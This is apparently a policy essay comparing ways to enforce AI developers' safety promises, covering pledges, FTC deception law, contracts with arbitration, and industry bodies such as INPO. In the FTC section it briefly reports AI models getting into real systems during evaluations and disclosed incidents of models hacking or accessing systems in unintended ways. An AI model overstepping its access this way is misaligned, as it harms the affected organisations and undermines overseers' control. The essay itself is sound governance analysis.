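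It is at least easy to tell whether a company has published a framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had done so after Seoul, fewer than the sixteen that originally signed, and more companies had joined since. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, then rated the twelve documents on 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and organises its own oversight. The criteria draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored low, which the researchers allow may be natural in a field with so little experience of risk management. Any young industry will also find it hard to meet criteria based partly on nuclear power.

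The finding about wording matters more for enforcement than the scores do. According to Stelling and colleagues, the commitments are often too vague to predict what a company will decide, or to check afterwards whether it kept its promise. Under the Seoul text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Ben Garfinkel, the director of GovAI, had expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough, but on this evidence they have helped less than he hoped. The scores can't show whether companies kept their promises, because they are based only on what companies wrote.

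*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) looks at how an outsider could check conduct instead. A reviewer can grade a company directly against its commitments, but the result then depends heavily on how the reviewer interprets them. A reviewer can also grade how mature the company's processes are. Alternatively, the company can first turn its commitments into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can verify. For example, a promise of strong security for model weights might become a rule that two employees must approve every copy, which a reviewer could check against the access logs. Controls are easier to follow than vague requirements, so they may also improve compliance. But the company, or a firm it hires, identifies or designs the controls. If a demanding promise becomes a set of easy controls, the company can pass the review without doing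 what the public thought it had promised.

### The Chinese companies' own version

Only one of the sixteen companies at Seoul, Zhipu, was Chinese. According to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments. Much of the text resembles Seoul's, sometimes word for word, including promises to test for severe threats and to be open about what models can do.

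The Chinese text has more on data security and critical infrastructure, and a specific line on open-source models, which matter a great deal to companies such as DeepSeek. It puts much less weight on thresholds, which are the core of the Seoul commitments, so a French developer that wanted to hold DeepSeek to a limit on cyber capability could cite little in the Chinese pledge. Singer suggests that the Chinese government wanted AI to help the economy, and may have thought red lines too restrictive when it was trying to show that it welcomed the technology.

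The Chinese pledge may have more force than its wording suggests. The alliance that led the work operates under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the think tank that announced the commitments belongs to the same ministry. Singer notes that recommendations and a self-discipline pledge from the alliance's working groups in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs can reasonably suspect that the new commitments will also become the basis for law, which gives it a reason to prepare. But any enforcement would come from the Chinese government, and foreign rivals would have no say in it.

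### A promise that Anthropic withdrew

Developers can also make promises in their own safety policies. Anthropic's policy included an unusually clear promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026, arguing that it made little sense unless competitors made it too.

The argument is serious, but it would have been just as good when Anthropic first made the promise, because the company already had competitors then. Since then, a pause had become a more realistic prospect, so Anthropic stood to lose more by keeping the promise. A company gains most from dropping a promise just before it has to keep it, which is also when everyone else most needs the promise to hold.

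Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which allow a company to change its approach if it publicly explains why, and Anthropic did explain. But the commitments also include a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot keep below its thresholds, with no exception for when rivals carry on regardless. One could argue that Anthropic's new policy is incompatible with that promise. Anthropic could reply that it sets the thresholds and that, under the commitments, approaches are expected to evolve. No court or panel has the job of settling this disagreement.

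### The White House Accord

The American government returned to pledges on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The White House also calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.) Every company that trains and deploys frontier models is supposed to have four layers of control:

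1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing from outside.
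4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

This is a real improvement on the 2023 commitments, which had no one to check them, but the auditor judges the controls against the developer's own intentions. The wording that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces asks for assessments of whether controls are "operating as intended". If a developer designs an alarm that goes off only in extreme cases, and the alarm works as designed, the auditor could truthfully report that all is well. The only word that could rule this out is "robust", which describes the internal controls but is not defined.

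None of the four layers includes a capability threshold or a duty to delay a release until the auditor has finished. The six companies promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, but as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*, they did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes that developers can choose their own auditors without government licensing, but is less happy with how little the Accord settles about the government's role. It asks which agency would decide whether controls are robust, whether a good audit protects a company from legal action, and what would happen to a new developer that never signed. In its view, a vague pledge can leave companies with too much freedom but also too little protection, since a government with no defined powers under the Accord could improvise sanctions. It cites the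 export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

Some detail followed. A White House AI task force adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and on 3 December it met the companies to set dates, which CNA reported:

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor; announce a process for internal controls that monitor alignment and keep models out of systems in unexpected ways |
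| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place; "aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord |

The auditors arrive a month before the deadline for the standards that might tell them what to measure, which is a little odd. It is also unclear whether "minimum internal standards" means one minimum for all six companies or a separate one for each. If each company sets its own, the Accord would repeat the Seoul arrangement, which obliges companies to have a rule but lets each write its own. The dates do help, because anyone can ask a company on 1 January whether it has hired an auditor, and an evasive answer would be hard to disguise.

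### The Paris Declaration

Both governments and companies signed the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026, so it might have combined binding firms directly with binding them through governments. The published counts of signatories disagree. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), which relies on a statement from the Canadian prime minister's office, lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, along with ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The copy published by the Dutch government lists nine leaders and nine companies. The declaration stayed open to new signatures, which could explain the additional leaders but not the missing company. Global News also counts Japan among the endorsers.

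The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, according to BetaKit. The US treasury secretary took part in the meeting, so the US government evidently knew what it was declining. Google and Meta had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier, and Anthropic and OpenAI signed both pledges. A developer can choose the pledge that suits it, or sign several and emphasise whichever is easiest to keep.

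The commitments include a common framework for evaluating models and a public repository of non-sensitive results in a standard format, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). If companies published comparable results, customers and rivals could notice a weak safeguard without an evaluator's private report. Governments also plan secure channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks, and have promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. Clear liability would give victims grounds to sue.

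But governments still have to do these things. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement contained no timetable and no sanctions, and that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he objected to nothing in the statement, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. He may be too pessimistic about the repository, which could do some good without any regulator, but he is surely right that the rest won't work without one if a company decides to ignore it.

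### When a broken pledge becomes deception

In the United States, a company that breaks a public promise may violate Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce and isn't specific to AI. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. It has used this law for years against companies that violated their own published privacy policies.

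The Cato Institute thinks the same could happen with the Accord, since the companies made their commitments in public. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, similarly argues that voluntary safety documents could become evidence in the FTC's investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. In one of his examples, Anthropic's prompt told Claude during some evaluations that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration made this false, and Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. But Section 5 protects consumers, and this false statement was made to a model. The FTC would need a public claim on which a customer might have relied, for example that Anthropic runs such tests in isolation.

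A pledge to the White House isn't obviously addressed to customers either, and a company could argue that it was speaking to the president. The Accord makes that defence harder, because its opening lines refer to building "trust with customers and the public". Whether the pledge was material would still be in question, and the answer would vary by customer. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its systems may well choose a supplier partly for its safeguards, but someone who wants help with a birthday speech probably doesn't.

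The FTC also has to want to bring the case. In December 2025 it set aside its own order against Rytr, whose AI tool could generate fake customer reviews, partly because the order "unduly burdens" AI innovation. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* explains that the administration's AI Action Plan had told the FTC to review its investigations and orders with innovation in mind. According to Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the FTC has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false claims about their products. A promise to hire an auditor is a claim about the company rather than the product, so a case over one would fall slightly outside the kind the FTC says it still wants. The 2026 subpoenas suggest that the FTC is at least willing to investigate.

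#### Vague promises

Some of the Accord's pledges and December deadlines would be easier for the FTC to enforce than others. If a company said it had hired an external auditor by 31 December and it hadn't, its statement would be plainly false. If it missed the date and admitted it, the FTC would have to argue that the earlier promise had misled people, which is harder. The pledge about the board committee is weaker still, because a company that promised only to "aim" for a meeting can say that it tried. A claim to have "robust internal controls" may be impossible to disprove unless the company had almost none.

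The pledge on hacking describes controls meant to "ensure" that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. Several signatories had already disclosed such incidents. If another occurred, the FTC could try to treat it as proof that the pledge was false, but the company would answer that it promised controls designed to prevent hacking and never guaranteed the result. The company could not easily blame the agent, because the FTC holds companies responsible for what their agents do, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. But responsibility for an agent's conduct does not by itself make the company's promise misleading. To show that, the FTC would probably need evidence that the controls were much weaker than the company had led customers to believe.

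#### Withdrawn promises

Withdrawing a pledge is an even better defence than wording it vaguely. According to Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, a policy statement the FTC proposed in July 2026 recognises that a company can change what consumers reasonably expect. The statement deals with AI companies that steer their models' answers away from what users expect, not with safety pledges, but the same logic should apply. Once Anthropic announced that it no longer promised to pause, a new customer could not reasonably claim to have relied on the promise. The FTC would have to show that Anthropic broke the promise while it was still in force, or had never meant to keep it.

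Existing customers have a somewhat better argument. In a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, the FTC objected when the company loosened its privacy policy and applied the new terms to data it had collected under the old ones. A business that signed a three-year contract because of a safety pledge might claim to be in a similar position. Its complaint would be weaker, though, because it may be able to switch suppliers, while Gateway's customers could not take their data back.

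#### What the FTC can impose

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order that forbids the company to repeat the conduct, and can seek penalties if the company breaks the order. Facebook, the best-known example, accepted an order over broken privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges of violating it. An AI developer under such an order would have a strong reason to keep its safety promises. But the order wouldn't bind its rivals, which could go on treating the same pledge as voluntary.

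FTC enforcement also gives developers an incentive to keep their pledges vague, because the agency can enforce a precise promise but has almost nothing to enforce in a promise to be responsible. If the FTC punished broken pledges more often, companies' lawyers would presumably advise them to write vaguer ones, unless every company had to use the same wording.

### The early release under a pledge

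In the invented case, the American developer releases its model before the evaluator has finished, which might not break any of the five pledges. Whether it broke the Seoul commitments would depend on where the developer had set its own threshold and whether it had said in its framework that it would wait for outside tests. The Accord requires an auditor for the controls but no delay before a release. In Paris, developers promised to make independent evaluation possible, and the American developer could point out that an evaluation is already under way.

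Suppose the three developers had instead published the exact rule in the example, with a common threshold and a ban on release before the tests are complete. The evaluator could then establish the breach from two dates and a capability score. The French and Chinese developers could complain to the FTC, but they could not sue under Section 5 themselves, and the agency could decline to act. They might sue under the Lanham Act, which lets companies sue over a competitor's false advertising, but they would have to persuade a court that the pledge was advertising and that they had lost business because of it.

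Even if the FTC were willing to act, it would probably need longer than the two months that the American developer gained, and a first order would not take back the profit. Without a fine, a developer that stood to gain $2 billion, as in the earlier example, would be deterred only if it expected to lose at least that much because customers stopped trusting it and rivals stopped testing in response. It could further reduce the legal risk by withdrawing the pledge just before the release and citing its competitors' behaviour.

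## Contracts and membership bodies that bind developers directly

Under a pledge, the French and Chinese developers in the invented case could complain about the American release, but they had no legal claim of their own, which a contract would give them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) compares direct agreements between developers with the Frontier Model Forum, whose members share information voluntarily and support outside research through a common fund. The paper praises the Forum's work on high-level principles and joint policy messages, but argues that direct relationships can produce deeper collaboration and binding commitments. A membership body can also bind developers if they agree when they join that it may fine or expel them.

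### What the contract has to contain

Vague wording weakens a contract as much as it weakens a pledge. A usable promise specifies the test, the score that triggers the duty, the evaluator, and the step that must wait for the results. It must also define that step, because a developer that gives a model to fifty business customers may say it hasn't released anything yet.

The evaluator needs a right of access, and the developers should probably choose the evaluator together. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, puts Anthropic's deal with Accenture at $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with a deal that size would risk a lot of money by giving the developer one bad report.

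Developers could go further and let the evaluator, or some other supervisor, stop a release. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) lists the rules that such a power would require, including a standard of evidence, a time limit, a right to a fast appeal, and a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend. If anyone overrides the supervisor, a public record should show who did it and why. The supervisor should also have to record its decisions not to act, because banking has shown that a supervisor can easily hold a power and never use it.

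When the parties disagree about a breach, they can go to arbitration, in which they appoint private judges and agree in advance to accept the ruling. This suits companies from different countries because the United States, France and China all belong to the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty under which national courts enforce foreign arbitration awards, with a few exceptions. A court can, for example, refuse to enforce an award that violates its own country's public policy.

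The arbitrators then need something to impose:

| Remedy | What the offender loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages | Whatever loss the claimant can prove | Rivals will struggle to prove a loss, and harm to the public doesn't count |
| Agreed damages | A sum that the contract fixes in advance | A court may reject or reduce a sum that it considers a penalty |
| Deposit | Money that a third party already holds | Members have to tie up cash, and a court may still call the forfeit a penalty |
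| Order to withdraw the model | The rest of the early sales | It has to come quickly, and a court may have to enforce it |
| Expulsion | The benefits of membership | The offender no longer has to follow the rule |

### Why rivals may recover very little

Contract damages compensate the claimant for its losses and usually ignore what the offender gained. To collect them, the French developer would have to identify customers it lost during the two months of early sales, then show that they would otherwise have bought its model and not Google's. The Chinese developer may have no customers in common with the American one, and would then have no loss that an arbitrator could count. If the early release brought in $2 billion and the two rivals could prove losses of $50 million between them, the American developer would owe $50 million. Courts make a company hand over the profits of a breach only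 in exceptional cases.

The people the rule is meant to protect aren't parties to the contract. If criminals used the model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital might sue, but only under ordinary liability law.

Fixing the damages in advance avoids the problem of proving loss, but the law on penalties limits which sums courts will enforce. American courts generally enforce an agreed sum only if it is reasonable compared with the expected or actual loss. French and Chinese courts can reduce a sum that is far too high. English law has been more generous since the UK Supreme Court's 2015 ruling in *Cavendish v Makdessi*, and courts there refuse to enforce a sum only if it is out of all proportion to the claimant's legitimate interest in having the other side perform. Developers could choose English law for their contract and argue that their interest in one another's restraint goes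 well beyond lost sales.

American courts judge the damages set in a contract against the claimant's loss, but deterrence depends on the offender's gain. If a firm stands to gain billions from a breach and the provable loss is in the millions, a sum large enough to deter the firm is likely to look like a penalty, which courts won't enforce. A deposit helps a little, because the offender has to go to court to get its money back and the other parties can wait.

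A developer expelled from a membership body loses only the benefits of membership. To increase those benefits, *Who Can Say No?* suggests that funders, insurers, cloud providers and customers deal only with developers that accept supervision. Losing computing power would be a serious penalty. But the largest cloud providers, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, each develop their own models or have invested in a developer, so they would be enforcing the rule against their own partners or competitors.

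### Directors, departures and outsiders

Holland & Knight name fiduciary duties, which require directors to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders, among the legal risks of agreements to slow down. Signing such an agreement is fairly easy to defend, because American courts tend to defer to honest, well-informed business decisions and the company gets its rivals' restraint in return. Complying is harder to defend once the company has a finished but unreleased model and a competitor outside the agreement is winning customers. A shareholder could then argue that the company should release the model and pay damages for breaking the contract.

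Anthropic is more exposed to this than it used to be. It raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), so it now answers to many shareholders. It is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. That protects a board that wants to keep the agreement but does little to stop a board from breaking it.

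A developer may also withdraw before the contract constrains it. If members can withdraw on thirty days' notice, one of them can give notice while its model is still in training and then release it without breaking the contract. *Who Can Say No?* recommends that the contract cover withdrawal, restructuring and evasion. The contract might require a year's notice and keep the duty in force for any model whose training began before the member left. It should also cover affiliates and successors, or the developer could transfer the model to a sister company that never signed. But fewer companies will want to sign a contract that is harder to leave.

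Companies that never sign have no obligations, and they profit from the members' restraint. The American Conservative quotes Amodei's view that regulation is the most effective way to slow the industry because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The magazine opposes his plan, which it expects to create a cartel that shuts out newcomers. A contract that requires a large deposit could also shut them out, since a start-up can't leave a billion dollars with a third party. Newcomers would find it easier to join if deposits rose with revenue, duties depended on a model's capabilities, and smaller members could share evaluation services.

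### Coordinating on pace

A contract about testing before release is comparatively modest. Some proposals would have developers coordinate on how fast they develop AI at all.

Under coordinated pausing, which Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, a developer whose model fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities stops the relevant work and tells the other participants, which stop similar work too. Work resumes once the developers understand the danger and have adequate safeguards against it. A company that finds a problem can therefore fix it without fear of falling behind its rivals. In June 2026 Anthropic called for something similar. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026) reports that the company wanted leading developers to find a coordinated way to pause, and thought it would be good for the world to have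 that option.

A contract that required every member to stop similar work when one company reported a failed test would be hard to write. Each member would want a say in how the others test. The leading company would have a reason to test leniently, while a company that had fallen behind might have a reason to test harshly, since reporting a failure would stop the competitors ahead of it. The contract would also have to define "similar work" for companies that train their models differently and don't want to explain how. An independent evaluator running the same tests at every company would solve some of these problems, though members would still argue about false alarms.

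In his September essay, Amodei proposes "democratic coordination", in which frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. This could take the form of a capability checkpoint. As Holland & Knight describe it, a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain success rate, for example, would have to pass specified alignment checks before further development or deployment. Unlike a coordinated pause, a checkpoint stops each company only when its own model reaches it, so an arbitrator could decide most cases from one company's records.

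Amodei also suggests limiting the inputs to AI progress: how much computing power goes into training, how developers structure their training runs, and how far they use AI to improve AI. Compliance with these limits would be harder to check than compliance with a ban on early releases. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* notes that the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. The article adds that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Embedded evaluators could see the difference, but only at companies that let them in. Amodei also concedes that limits on inputs may be "gameable".

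*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that an agreement on testing would not be enough if it left the pace of research alone. The paper models a race in which each lab chooses how much of its effort goes into research. If only one lab held back, its rivals would, surprisingly, cut the share of effort they put into research from 50 to 35 percent, but a common rule would set that share for all of them. Audits that made safety research more productive would lower the risk, but labs would then race faster because racing had become safer, which would cancel 26–34% of the reduction. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, and real companies may respond differently. Still, a company that gets its safeguards approved faster may well use the time it saves to build its next AI model.

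Such agreements also raise legal problems. Within eight days of Amodei's essay, four consumers had sued over an alleged agreement to slow AI (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

Amodei never presented coordination between companies as a substitute for law. The Indian Express quotes him arguing in September that legislation takes time and AI is moving very quickly, so companies should work on standards in parallel. By November he seemed to expect less from companies. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes him as writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", and UA.News reports his view that only law can ensure widespread compliance.

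He also announced that Anthropic would delay the main stage of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. The company had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and related work, and was transferring more than 100 other employees. This is a sacrifice if Anthropic goes through with it. But Anthropic has no obligation to anyone to delay, so no other company could have taken it to arbitration if it had started training in December.

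### The Bangladesh Accord

Clothing brands have already tried a binding safety contract. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, many of whom made clothes for Western companies. Within weeks, brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Around 200 companies eventually joined, including H&M, Adidas, Primark and Marks & Spencer, according to The Independent's *Trade unions reach $2.3m settlement on Bangladeshi textile factory safety*.

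Under the Accord, independent engineers inspected the factories that supplied the brands and published what they found. Each brand had to require its suppliers to make the repairs, help ensure that the suppliers could afford them, and stop buying from any factory that refused. Each brand contributed to the programme according to how much it bought, up to $500,000 a year. Engineers inspected more than 1,600 factories in the first five years, and by 2018 the Accord reported that over four-fifths of the hazards found in the first inspections had been fixed. These are the programme's own figures, but they are based on follow-up inspections by engineers, and the Accord published each factory's progress.

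Under Article 5 of the Accord, disputes went first to a steering committee with equal numbers of union and company representatives, which had 21 days to decide. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, and the courts of the brand's home country could enforce the award.

Two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, used this clause against two brands in 2016. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* and its other announcements give the unions' side: the brands had not made their factories fix hazards in time, and had not ensured that the factories had the money to do so. The dates come from the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018), a press release by the body in The Hague that administered both cases:

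| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July and 11 October 2016 | The unions begin the two cases |
| 3 February 2017 | The three arbitrators take office |
| 4 September 2017 | They rule that they can hear the claims, and keep the brands' names confidential |
| December 2017 and January 2018 | The brands settle, one after the other |
| March 2018 | Planned date of the main hearing, which never took place |
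| 17 July 2018 | The arbitrators close both cases after the brands meet the settlement terms |

IndustriALL announced that, in the second settlement, the brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and another $300,000 to a fund for supply-chain workers. The repair money comes to at most about $13,000 per factory. LALIVE's *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh* (2018) reports that the unions expected the two settlements together to cover more than 200 factories.

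The cases show that a private contract can make large companies pay for safety in another country without waiting for that country's government to act. UNI's general secretary said the cases proved the Accord could hold companies accountable (IndustriALL, 2018). The payments support her claim, but the arbitrators never decided whether either brand had broken the agreement, so later claimants had no ruling on what its duties meant. The brands' names also stayed secret, so shoppers couldn't hold the alleged breaches against them.

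For AI developers, the most useful part of the design is that unions could bring claims, so a brand like H&M didn't have to sue a competitor like Adidas. The unions represented the people in the buildings, didn't compete with the brands, and were unlikely to need the same leniency later. An AI contract could give a similar right to a nonprofit or an independent supervisor. Choosing one would be harder, because no organization can speak for everyone whose bank or hospital might suffer a cyberattack the way a union can speak for garment workers. METR would know the most, but a developer it took to arbitration might never give it access again.

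Other features of the Accord would carry over to AI less well. Its inspectors looked for missing fire doors and overloaded columns, physical defects that an engineer could identify and that stayed in place. The brands were mostly policing their suppliers, whereas AI developers would have to police themselves. Delay is an even bigger problem, since the hearing would have taken place 20 months after the first claim. That was tolerable in Bangladesh because fire doors make a factory safer even if they are installed late, but an AI developer may have released several new models by then.

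The Accord also failed to bring in Walmart, Gap and other North American companies, which objected to its legal obligations and founded their own Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, with weaker commitments. Developers that dislike a strict AI contract could do the same, and customers would struggle to tell the two labels apart.

### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. One company's accident had damaged all of them. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* notes that public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979. Joseph Rees named his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* after this shared vulnerability.

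Every company that runs a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to INPO. Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other operators visits each plant, watches employees work and reviews records. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, but chief executives learn at a private annual meeting how their plants compare with others. Rees thought the embarrassment of a poor rating in front of peers was one of INPO's strongest tools.

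Federal rules require operators to insure their plants against accidents, and most buy this cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer they jointly own. The insurer requires INPO membership and bases its premiums partly on INPO's ratings. A bad rating therefore also costs an operator money every year, without anyone having to prove a breach or a loss. Expulsion from INPO would threaten the insurance an operator needs to stay in business.

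The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a hard test of this system. INPO had criticised its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, for years, and the company had repeatedly promised to improve. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, learned that control room operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO judged the company's recovery plan inadequate. In early 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company's board a letter harshly criticising the management. The company's two most senior executives left soon afterwards, and the plant restarted in 1989 under new managers.

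INPO could diagnose the problem at Peach Bottom but couldn't make the company fix it until the NRC closed the plant. The company was then losing money every day, so its directors gave INPO's opinion great weight. The NRC also needed INPO, because a regulator can order a shutdown more easily than it can fix a company's management.

Reactor safety improved a great deal in INPO's first two decades, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. But the NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators learned from experience, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Both INPO and the NRC also missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid.

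In his Live Science article, Akhil Bhardwaj calls for an AI version of INPO, in which developers would evaluate one another's models before deployment, agree on red lines and undergo independent audits. AI developers share some of the nuclear industry's vulnerability to an incident at a single firm. Australia, for example, responded to OpenAI's incident there with plans to regulate every frontier developer. There are also few enough frontier developers for their chief executives to meet in one room.

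Nuclear operators in 1979 mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they risked little by showing each other their control rooms. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, compete for the same customers, and thezvi observes that intellectual property is part of why evaluators haven't received the access developers promised them. Developers could use independent inspectors instead of engineers borrowed from rivals, though they would lose some of the peer pressure. Federal law also doesn't require a developer to buy insurance before it trains a model, so there is no compulsory policy to attach a rating to.

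The lack of a regulator matters most, and Bhardwaj himself argues that private coordination works only within a broader system that includes public authority. If an AI version of INPO gave a developer a rating of 5, the developer could keep operating despite the critical report, as Peach Bottom's owner did before March 1987.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried a membership body with weaker enforcement. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada, and made it a condition of membership. Companies committed to codes covering areas such as pollution prevention, process safety and emergency planning. For more than a decade they largely assessed themselves, and the association didn't expel members for poor performance.

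Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme reduced emissions in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used data from 1987 to 1996 from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which plants report how much of each toxic chemical they release. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity, compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business, and then compared companies in the programme with chemical companies outside it. Members were dirtier than comparable companies to begin with. Emissions fell over the period for both members and non-members, and King and Lenox found no sign that the programme had sped up the improvement; if anything, members improved more slowly.

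This doesn't show that joining made a company worse. Companies with bad reputations had the most to gain from the label, and they may have been slow to improve for unrelated reasons. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to separate the two effects, using data up to 2001 and a statistical method meant to correct for who chose to join. Their conclusion was even harsher. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

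Yet *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, estimated that the programme reduced the likelihood of an accident at members' plants by more than two-thirds. One plausible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Members would therefore have had their own reasons to follow the code on process safety, but much less reason to follow the one on pollution.

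If this explanation is right, an AI body without sanctions might still be worth having for some purposes. A developer doesn't want its agents to break out of a test environment, and could benefit from a code on how to contain them. A rule that makes it hold back a finished model for two months is more like the pollution code, because waiting hurts the developer and mostly benefits other people.

Researchers could judge Responsible Care because federal law required members and non-members to report the same emissions in the same format. AI has no comparable database, so a similar body might fail for years before anyone could show it. But there is less sign so far in AI that the worst performers are using membership to hide their records, since the Frontier Model Forum's members disclosed the most under the 2023 White House commitments. That could change if membership became valuable as a label.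 Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade association programmes in 2003 and found that dirtier companies tended to join unless the association was willing to expel members.

The chemical association responded to the criticism by requiring outside certification of members' management systems from the mid-2000s, so the studies above describe the programme at its weakest.

### The early release under a contract

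Suppose the three developers in the invented case have signed a fairly strong contract. Each has placed $1 billion with an escrow agent (a neutral third party holding the money) in Switzerland. The contract makes the evaluator's certificate binding on whether the model is above the threshold and whether the tests are complete. Arbitrators can also issue emergency orders. Under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, a common choice, the emergency arbitrator is meant to issue such an order within 15 days of receiving the file.

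| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The American developer releases the model |
| Day 2 | The evaluator certifies that the model is above the threshold and the tests are incomplete |
| Day 5 | The French and Chinese developers begin arbitration and ask for an emergency order |
| Day 20 | An emergency arbitrator orders the American developer to suspend sales |
| Day 60 | The evaluator finishes its tests |
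| After a year or more | The arbitrators give their final ruling on the deposit |

If the American developer obeys the order, it has made early sales for 20 of the 60 days. With the $2 billion gain from the earlier example spread evenly, it keeps about $670 million and can expect to lose its $1 billion deposit, leaving it about $330 million worse off. If it ignores the order, it keeps the full $2 billion, loses the same deposit and comes out $1 billion ahead. The contract therefore deters the release only if the developer expects somebody to enforce the order.

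An American court would have to enforce the order. The developer could argue that an emergency order isn't a final award, that the agreement illegally restricts competition, or that keeping an American model off the market at a Chinese company's request would be against public policy. The US government might support the developer on the last point. So even with a contract, the rivals depend on the American state at this stage.

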